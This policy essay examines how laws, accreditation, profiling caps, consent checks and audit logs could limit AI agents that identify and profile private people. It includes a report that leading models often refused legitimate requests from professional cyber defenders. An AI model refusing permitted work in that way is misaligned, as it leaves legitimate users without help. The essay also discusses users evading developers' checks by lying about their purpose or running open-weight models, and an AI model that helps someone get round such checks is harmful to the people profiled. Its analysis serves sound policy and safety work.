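Since 1970, American law has regulated consumer reports, the dossiers that credit bureaus and background-check companies compile on people's debts, jobs and similar matters. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* allows a company to supply one only on the subject's written instructions or for listed purposes, such as deciding on a loan, a job or an insurance policy. The list doesn't include journalism or general investigation.

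A new customer has to identify itself to the company selling the report, certify its purpose and promise not to use the report for anything else. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* require the company to make a reasonable effort to verify the customer's identity and stated use. An employer also needs the applicant's written permission, and usually has to show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. People can generally find out who obtained a report on them in the past year, or in the past two years if it was for a job, so they can catch misuse that the company missed.

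The verification step can fail badly. In the early 2000s, fraudsters posing as small businesses bought records on more than 163,000 people from the data broker ChoicePoint. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, said in 2006 that ChoicePoint had ignored obvious warning signs, such as applicants who gave a rented mailbox as their business address. ChoicePoint paid $15 million to settle the case.

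Congress restricted access to driver records in 1994, five years after an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. The fan had hired a private investigator, who got her address from California's motor vehicle department. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on release and use of certain personal information* (2023) lets state motor vehicle departments release a driver's name and address only for listed uses, including court proceedings, insurance claims and notices about towed cars. A shorter list of uses applies to photographs, social security numbers and medical details. Most companies that resell the information must record who received it and why, and keep those records for five years. Lying to obtain a record is illegal, and the driver can sue anyone who knowingly misuses it, with minimum damages of $2,500.

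Even a legitimate user can stretch a permitted purpose. Lawyers in South Carolina who were suing car dealers used the exception for court proceedings to obtain the details of tens of thousands of car buyers, then wrote to them to recruit clients. In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the exception didn't cover recruitment. The buyers knew whom to sue because the lawyers had put their names on the letters, but people get no such notice when a stranger keeps a dossier on them on a laptop.

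An AI company could also ask users to certify a purpose, but without a law like these, a user who lied would only be breaking the company's terms of service. The company could usually do no more than close the account.

### Licensing investigators

The driver-record law lets licensed private investigators use the records, but only for purposes the law already allows. Most American states license private investigators. California, for example, requires thousands of hours of paid experience, a background check and an exam, and it can revoke the licence. Britain passed a law in 2001 that allowed for similar licensing, but its governments did not use that part for more than two decades.

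A licence is evidence of an investigator's training and record, but it gives no information about the client. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire paid Docusearch, an online firm whose president held a valid Florida investigator's licence, to find out where a woman worked. A subcontractor phoned her under a pretext and got her to reveal her workplace. The client then drove there and killed her.

An AI agent now does the work that Docusearch did. To prevent a similar murder, a developer has to check the person giving it instructions.

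### Whose face may a user search for?

Under a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, the face-recognition company Clearview AI may not give most private businesses and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, but it can still sell access to government agencies. Before the settlement, BuzzFeed News found that large retailers had tried the tool. A court can enforce the settlement, whereas Clearview could have dropped a voluntary policy. But limiting access to government agencies does not stop police from arresting someone on a match alone.

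PimEyes is a face-search website that sells to the public but tells users to search only for their own faces. In 2022, a New York Times reporter tested it on a dozen colleagues who had agreed to take part, and it found photographs of all of them. Nothing stopped her from searching for someone who hadn't agreed. Two years later, two Harvard students connected PimEyes to a pair of smart glasses and identified strangers they met in public.

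The PimEyes rule is sensible, but PimEyes did not check that users followed it. A company could enforce the rule by comparing a live picture of the user with the uploaded photograph.

### When British officials watch an open profile

British officials can usually look at someone's open social media profile once without authorisation. But they may need authorisation if they keep returning to the profile to build up a picture of the person, according to the Home Office's code of practice on covert surveillance.

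To get an authorisation, an official explains in writing why the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and what it might reveal about other people. A senior colleague decides whether to grant it, and a local council also needs a magistrate's approval. The authorisation normally lasts three months. Inspectors from an independent commissioner's office later examine the records, and anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a tribunal.

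Only this scheme treats repeated viewing of public material as a reason to require permission, which makes it especially relevant to agents. However, it relies on officials to recognise when repeated viewing has become surveillance, and if an official never applies for permission, inspectors have no application to review. Software could help by counting the visits and stopping at the third.

Counting visits would also miss an agent that copies, in one visit, everything an official would once have gathered over several weeks. A better trigger might be how much information the agent collects about one person. The rule covers only public authorities, so a newspaper or a jealous neighbour can monitor an open profile without seeking approval.

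### How AI companies vet security researchers

AI developers already vet users for sensitive cybersecurity work. A model that finds a security flaw can help the system's owner repair it or help a criminal break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work for this reason. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels at which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions.

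| Level | Who can apply | Main evidence | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organisations | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | Proof of earlier testing work or accreditation, plus staff background checks | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test those systems, and a need for more than Red Team Access | 25 |

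Anthropic may ask individuals for a live selfie as well as their ID. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, and it reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. Approved users must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic still forbids extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent at every level. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

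OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, while governments have a separate application form. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants go through a government ID check. They also need a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to take over a trusted account.

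Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By the autumn, both companies accepted individuals at their lowest access level and reserved the riskiest work for organisations.

It is hard to tell how well these programmes prevent abuse, because neither company's programme guide gives the number of applicants rejected or of approved users later caught misusing the models. The burden on honest users is easier to see. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that the leading models often refused requests from many professional cyber defenders.

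Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. After finding an error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individuals, apologised, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision. A freelance investigator who lost access in the middle of a case might fail to collect evidence before a platform deleted it.

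### What a programme for investigators would verify

The security programmes depend on the system owner's permission. A tester may attack a bank's network because the bank has agreed, and Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The nearest equivalent in an investigation would be permission from the person under investigation, but a commander who shelled a hospital won't give it.

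Somebody else therefore has to approve the search. A newsroom could use an editor who isn't working on the story, and a human rights organisation could use an ethics committee. The AI company would first verify that the organisation exists and has published competent work. For each case, the approver would record the question, the people investigators may identify and the reason. The agent would identify only those people. An outside reviewer would read a sample of the records, and the company would suspend an organisation that couldn't justify its searches.

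Approving each case as well as each user addresses the risk that a detective who uses the tools honestly in one case will misuse them in another. It also slows investigators down, because they often don't know at the start whose name they will need. The approver could allow a search for "whoever commanded this unit in March", which is narrow even though it names nobody.

Anthropic's rules for client work suggest a way to help people who could never qualify to use the tools themselves. With separate approval, a security firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf, but the customer can't instruct the model and receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A victims' charity could offer a similar service to the woman whom an anonymous account keeps threatening. Its staff could identify the sender and give the name to a lawyer or a court, but not to her. A violent man who told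 the same story would then not get his former partner's name. But an unscrupulous lawyer could pass the name on, and the charity would need enough staff to judge each story.

The records themselves are a danger because a newspaper's searches would show the AI company whom the paper was about to expose, and that could be one of the company's own executives. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep such data in cloud storage they control. A newsroom could do the same and open the records to a reviewer only after a complaint, though the AI company would then be much less likely to spot abuse itself.

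*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes broader controls of this kind for all the most capable AI systems. Access would depend on legitimate need and organisational responsibility. The provider would verify identities and keep logs so that it could trace each use to an accountable party, and it could revoke access. Applying these restrictions to every task in open-source investigation would be far too broad, because nobody should need a credential to use a pharmacy sign to work out where a video was filmed. The restrictions could apply only to identifying or profiling private people.

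### Limiting how many people one account can profile

Capping how many people each account can profile would restore some of the protection that a shortage of skilled labour used to provide. If a dossier takes 30 hours, a full-time investigator could produce about one a week, so a limit of one private person per account per week would keep each user to roughly that rate. Most people never investigated nearly that much, so a developer could set the default limit far lower and let accredited organisations ask for more.

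Under a cap of one profile a week, a single account would need about 192 years to profile the 10,000 people who signed a petition. But 10,000 accounts could do it in a week, so the cap works only if the company verifies that each account belongs to a different real person. The company also has to recognise when separate requests concern the same person, which means keeping a list of everyone its users have looked up.

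A cap does nothing for someone whom a single stalker wants to find. He needs only one profile.

Limiting the number of profiles would achieve more than limiting the money spent on each one. In the contest with professional investigators, the agent still found most of its answers with less than a quarter of its larger budget.

### Asking the subject

Consent is the strictest test, and it suits some uses. Headhunters could reasonably ask candidates for permission before an AI agent profiles them, as American employers already must before obtaining a consumer report. Lin and colleagues built a working system that used public data only if the people it described had authorised its use.

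Consent also helps people who want to know what strangers can find out about them, such as the woman checking whether her new address is online. A company could compare a live selfie with her photo ID to tell her from a former partner using her name, then limit the search to her own details. It would have to be careful with people who share her name. The check would fail if her partner could force her to take it, so it might be better to send the results to a support worker.

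Under the driver-record law, when a request falls outside the permitted uses, the motor vehicle department may send the driver a copy of the request and explain that it won't release the record unless the driver agrees. An AI company could also forward requests if it had a safe way to reach the subject. This would suit a former classmate who wants to get back in touch. In a corruption inquiry, it would warn the suspect, so investigators would need an exemption, perhaps with notice after publication instead.

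### Slowing agents down at the source

Even the best AI agent needs access to data to investigate. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit how fast software can request users' data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports.

Limits on how much each account can read would affect mass profiling much more than a single search. The Reddit users AutoProfiler studied averaged 857 posts and comments each. If a platform let each account read 100 of these an hour, an agent could read one such user's history in under nine hours, but reading the histories of 10,000 users would take almost ten years. An operator with 100 accounts could finish in about five weeks, so the platform would also have to detect accounts that work together.

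Limits on automated copying would hurt legitimate investigators too. After an attack, they may need to copy thousands of posts before users or platforms delete them, and a platform that blocks automated copying makes it harder to document crimes that its users have filmed. A platform could let accredited archives copy faster, but it would then have to decide which archives to trust.

### Accreditation favours large institutions

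Volunteers built much of modern open-source investigation. Many of the Sedition Hunters who identified Capitol rioters had no employer, professional body or certificate to vouch for that work. A programme modelled on the security schemes would probably keep them at the lowest level, because both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their higher levels for organisations. That requirement would not exclude a police force with a record of wrongful arrests.

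Anthropic's rules for small security firms show how a company might judge applicants by their work instead of their status. A firm without the usual accreditations can qualify if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. Volunteer groups could submit past investigations, including any they had to correct. This would help established groups more than talented newcomers, who have no past work to submit. An accredited group could give newcomers supervised access, much as Trace Labs has judges review its volunteers' findings.

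Whoever controls the list can also misuse it. In June 2026, the Trump administration decided which customers could use OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to it as a long-term default. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes confusion over the administration's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to advanced models. Those decisions concerned hacking, but a newspaper investigating the government would have much more to fear if officials chose who could use investigative tools.

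Caps and consent checks are less open to this objection, because they can apply equally to a volunteer and a national newspaper. But permitted-purpose rules can be as exclusive as accreditation. Neither American list of permitted purposes includes a category for reporters, and the driver-record law's research exception forbids publishing the information or using it to contact anyone.

### The easiest users to accredit

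A government can satisfy almost any identity check, and it can often write the law that gives it a mandate. Existing schemes treat this as a reason for trust. The driver-record law lets any government agency obtain records to carry out its functions. The consumer-report law lets companies give a government agency anyone's name, addresses and employers, even if the agency has none of the purposes the law usually requires.

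Governments may also do the most harm with an investigative agent. A stalker endangers one person or a few, while a government can profile everyone who signed a petition and arrest them. A legal mandate offers little reassurance when the law itself bans a religion or a political party.

A developer could apply the same caps to governments as to everyone else and raise them only for specific cases that an independent judge had approved. It could also prohibit some uses by contract. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Such limits depend on the developer's willingness to lose a powerful customer, and the government can look for another supplier.

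British-style authorisation holds up better because it binds officials whichever company's tools they use. But it depends on inspectors and courts that the government doesn't control. In a country without them, the officials who want the surveillance would approve it themselves.

### Agents that nobody supervises

None of an AI developer's checks work if the user can run an agent without that developer. Openflows' *OpenOSINT* describes a free program that takes an email address, username or phone number, runs a series of search tools without the user having to switch between them by hand, and writes a structured report.

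A program like this needs a language model to direct it. The company behind a commercial model can still verify the user and limit his searches, but nobody can if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer. That model doesn't have to match the best commercial ones, because Lermen and colleagues had already identified hundreds of forum users with the models on sale by February 2026.

A developer's access limits could still stop people who won't install such software, including many who act on a sudden impulse. That group will shrink as the software becomes easier to use. Refusing honest users also becomes harder to defend when a determined stalker can get the same help elsewhere, so a developer has to weigh how many people its limits actually stop.

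Accreditation, consent checks and profiling caps stop working once the user leaves the developer's service, but rules for data holders still apply. A motor vehicle department can refuse to release a driver's address whichever model wrote the request, and a platform can slow down any agent that reads its pages. Neither can control records that somebody has already copied and posted elsewhere.

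## Who answers for an investigation that an AI carried out?

When an AI agent names the wrong person, someone should have to explain how it happened and put it right. The Berkeley Protocol gives that responsibility to the investigator. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says accountability requires identifiable people, a body such as a regulator or court that can question them, possible consequences, and records of what they did and why. An AI agent can supply only the records. It can't testify under oath, pay damages or lose a licence.

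### Who could explain the finding in court?

Suppose an AI agent concludes from scattered posts that a particular man attacked the cyclist. The investigator gives the man's name to the police, and prosecutors charge him. The defence could call three witnesses to find out how he was identified.

The *user*, here the investigator, knows what she asked and which of the agent's sources she opened, but may not know what else the agent searched. The *deployer*, the organisation that set up the agent, knows which tools and databases the agent could use and how long the logs last. The *developer*, the company that trained the model, can describe the model's training and its error rates in tests, but probably knows nothing about this case.

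*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the record-keeping between developers and deployers. Developers should build agents that can log their inputs, tool use, results and rejected plans. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own work and protect the logs from tampering. This division sets out what each organisation should store, but it doesn't provide a court with a witness who can vouch for the whole finding.

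The person who relies on a finding is usually the best person to answer for it, because she can check it first and can refuse to use it. She doesn't need to understand the model to check it. If the agent reports that a roofline matches a certain street, she can compare the two herself and testify about her own comparison, as she would if an anonymous caller had suggested the street. A name that rests on forty weak clues is harder to check. If she can't explain why the clues fit this man better than anyone else, she should treat his name as an unproven lead.

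But users shouldn't have to answer for everything. One user can't discover that a model invents a source in one case out of fifty, but a company that tests it on thousands of cases can, so the developer should answer for faults of that kind. The deployer should answer for giving the agent access it didn't need, or for deleting the logs too early.

### What a usable record would hold

According to OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol*, a court can't regard information as reliable if investigators used unsound methods to collect or preserve it. So a record of an agent's work would need to let an outsider check at least the following.

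| What the record holds | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions, word for word | Whether the question assumed an answer |
| Who approved the search, and why | Whether anyone had authority for it |
| Each source as captured, with its address, time and hash | Whether the page supports the claim |
| The searches and other steps, in order | What the agent looked for and what it skipped |
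| The candidates it rejected | Whether it considered other people fairly |
| The model's version, settings and tools | Whether an expert is testing the same system |

Existing logs often don't record who authorised an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds that many logs help developers debug an agent but don't help anyone hold it to account. For example, a log may show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised it to contact that recipient.

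The agent's own account of its work isn't enough either. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) recommends evidence of completion that someone can check independently. If an agent reports that it looked for an alibi and found none, the record should contain the searches it ran and the pages it opened. The paper also recommends recording which conclusions depend on which facts. If the investigator later learns that the agent confused two men with the same name, she can find every statement that depends on the mistake.

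The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have logging capabilities. Its list of high-risk uses includes some police work, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence, but probably doesn't cover a reporter or a jealous neighbour using a general-purpose assistant to investigate someone.

Even a perfect log can't establish that the agent reasoned well. As *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains, a digital signature can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, but an unaltered record can still contain a wrong inference. The log might show that the agent read two men's profiles and named one of them, but not why it chose him. An expert could remove one clue at a time and rerun the model to see when the answer changes. That would give the court some evidence of which clues mattered, if the developer still had the same version of the model.

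### The log is also a dossier

A record of rejected candidates helps the defence, but it is also a list of innocent people with reasons for suspecting them. Suppose a human rights group runs 200 searches, each for one person, and its agent considers 40 candidates per search. The logs would hold 8,000 entries linking people to crimes, and at least 7,800 of those entries would be about somebody the group wasn't looking for.

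The group could delete these entries to comply with data minimisation, but then nobody could check whether the agent had dismissed the real culprit. To reduce this problem, the group could give an outside body the entries' hash values and order, but not their contents. That body could then detect a secret deletion without learning whom the agent had considered. However, if the group deletes an innocent man's entry for good reasons, a court can see only that something is missing. *From Agent Traces to Trust* acknowledges this conflict between minimisation and protection against tampering.

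A reasonable compromise would be to encrypt the entries on rejected candidates, give the key to someone outside the investigation, and delete the entries once the time for appeals or libel claims has passed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly recommends limits on access and retention, and a way to extract only the evidence a particular dispute requires.

### The Justice Department's memorandum

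American prosecutors now have instructions to ask companies about such records. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), the guidance's central test is whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people instructed, decided and did, and of what the AI did. Prosecutors may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, including those of other companies.

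The memorandum creates no new legal duty and doesn't require any particular method of keeping records, as the department states on its cover page (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The guidance matters mainly to companies already under federal investigation. A firm that profiles people and keeps no logs doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the memorandum, but it may struggle to persuade prosecutors that it took misconduct seriously.

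Delegating a task to AI doesn't protect a company or its staff from criminal liability, though unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make them guilty. If a detective agency's AI agent broke into a stranger's email account, the agency couldn't prove that its controls were effective just by showing that it had told the agent to "follow the law". Prosecutors would still have to prove whatever knowledge or intent the offence requires.

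The memorandum also raises a problem for journalists. It says prosecutors should examine whether choices such as zero data retention, where an AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs, were reasonable. A newspaper might choose zero data retention to protect its sources. If it kept the logs itself, a court might order it to produce them. Robinson's list of things to watch includes how retention choices made to comply with privacy laws are treated.

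### Can a witness repeat what a chatbot said?

In American federal courts, an expert witness must show that her methods, including any AI she used, are reliable. The rules are less clear for other witnesses. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

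The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that AI output would have to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion, even when no expert presents it. After public comments, the committee revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

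Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would usually consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the AI reached its result, the judge should usually find the method unreliable. An expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and showing that it rarely makes mistakes.

Judges would also ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand. A prosecutor couldn't simply cite an agent's success at identifying forum users who all had public profiles, because the man in a blurred video might not have one.

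Bellin prefers the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody told them outside court. He would extend it to what an AI told them, and use the existing framework to decide which statements to admit. Furman reports that the committee doubts that the present hearsay rule applies, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But this isn't a strong objection to extending the rule, which often keeps out a person's statement when that person can't come to court. It would be sensible to keep out a chatbot's unsupported accusation too.

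Neither solution is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised draft out for comment and planned to consult technology experts first. It scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

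The committee has a separate draft on deepfakes, which it may hold in reserve. Under that draft, a defendant who claimed that AI had generated the assault video would first have to present some evidence of this. The prosecution would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. The investigator's records of where and when she captured it would help.

### What can the person named do?

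Most people in dossiers never end up in court, so rules of evidence don't protect them. Their strongest rights are in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It normally requires a company that orders a dossier on someone to tell that person within a month. The subject can ask for a copy, have errors corrected, and in some circumstances have the file deleted. They can also claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Unlike libel law, the GDPR also covers accurate information.

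The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. A man who keeps a file about his neighbour on his laptop could claim this exemption. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Lindqvist* (2003) that it doesn't cover publishing personal data on an open website. The exemption also doesn't cover companies that provide the means of processing the data, so an AI developer may owe the neighbour duties even if the man doesn't.

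EU countries must also make exemptions for journalism where necessary for free expression. The exemptions vary, but they don't depend on having a press card. In *Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a man who filmed Latvian police officers and put the video on YouTube might qualify. A volunteer investigator could therefore qualify if she meant to inform the public.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's consumer privacy law is one of the strictest state laws, but it excludes most publicly available information, and open-source dossiers mainly contain such information.

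Someone falsely accused by an AI agent can sue for defamation, but the first American decision on a chatbot's false statements shows how difficult it can be to win. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

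*Walters v. OpenAI* doesn't settle what would happen if a user believed a false accusation and acted on it. A man who lost his job over it could show damage, but he would still have to prove fault. A general warning about errors might count for less if the agent had supplied a long report with citations. He could also sue the user who posted the accusation, if he could identify them.

Laws against doxxing can apply even when the information is accurate. Illinois lets victims sue people who publish their identifying details to harm or harass them. In the Netherlands, it has been a crime since 2024 to obtain or share personal data in order to intimidate someone, so a stalker can commit an offence by acquiring an address, before he posts it. But a law that requires malicious intent does little for a person like Sunil Tripathi, because many of the Reddit users who accused him thought they were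 helping to catch a bomber.

The EU's AI Act goes further by prohibiting one way of building an investigative tool. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or security-camera footage. The ban applies regardless of what a user intends or whether a victim complains. But it is narrow, and doesn't cover an agent that compiles a dossier from text or collects photographs of one named person.

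Enforcement can also be difficult. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million under the GDPR. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

### When the government is the investigator

A government agency may also not have to tell a person that it has a file on them. American agencies often need a warrant to obtain sensitive records from a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one for seven days of phone location data. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended that reasoning to much shorter periods.

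Agencies avoid this requirement by buying data. They argue that the warrant rule applies when they force a company to hand over records, but not when they pay for them. Just Security recounts that US Special Operations Command bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The data meets the Berkeley Protocol's definition of open-source information if the seller would sell it to anyone.

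Language models make such purchases more useful. Older software mostly linked records that shared a name or a phone number. An analyst with a language model can start from a characteristic and ask, for example, who in the data is likely to attend a protest against immigration raids. The answer may be wrong, and a person put on a watchlist because of it has little chance of challenging it.

This was the background to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic's contract for a pilot programme on classified military systems prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google.

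The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the restriction was unnecessary because the law already barred mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said its own agreement banned it too. But Just Security points out that the government doesn't count buying commercial data as surveillance. A contract that bans "mass domestic surveillance" without defining it might therefore allow an agency to buy data on millions of people's movements and have a model analyse it.

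Congress could close this gap for every supplier at once. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate didn't take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was pending in mid-2026. Under the policy then in force, each agency decided for itself which purchased data was sensitive and which safeguards to apply.

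Federal employees' AI prompts count as official records only in narrow circumstances. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that don't create records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight. If an agency created no such records, a citizen who suspected that an AI agent had flagged her would have no records to request.

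### Should the law restrict profiling itself?

Most of these remedies become available only after somebody has published, sold or acted on the information, and many people never learn who investigated them. That is a strong reason to regulate the compiling of dossiers itself. A legislature could extend the approach of America's consumer-report law, so that anyone who used an AI agent to profile a private person would need a permitted purpose and would normally have to notify the subject. It could also let subjects sue without proving financial loss, since someone who has spent months afraid of a stalker may not have lost any money.

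Restricting the compilation of public facts has a precedent. Finland makes some tax records public, and two Finnish companies published the income and assets of 1.2 million people in a newspaper and offered the data through a text-message service. The authorities stopped them from publishing on that scale, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the restriction. The court accepted that reporters could use the tax records, but it did not accept that publishing them wholesale in this way was journalism.

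Journalists have good reason to fear broader limits. A duty to notify could warn the subject of a corruption inquiry, and a list of permitted purposes could leave out reporting, as the American lists do. Governments can also misuse privacy law. In 2018, Romania's data protection authority used the GDPR to demand that the investigative outlet RISE Project reveal how it got information for a story involving a powerful politician, and threatened fines of up to €20 million.

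American limits would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and treated creating and sharing information as speech. A ban on compiling public facts might fail for the same reason. Limits on what the government may buy would not raise this problem, because they don't restrict anyone's speech.

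A narrower law could meet much of the journalists' objection. It could cover only the automated profiling of private people, and exempt anyone who means to inform the public, whether or not they work for a newspaper. It could also delay notice until after publication and protect sources from disclosure.

A stalker could falsely claim the journalism exemption, just as he can lie to a chatbot. But a judge can order him to hand over his messages and answer questions under oath about what he planned to publish, which neither a model nor an AI company can do. The judge could still rule wrongly, and a freelance reporter might run out of money before proving her work was genuine. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring whoever sues to show early that the case has merit, and to pay the reporter's legal costs if it doesn't.
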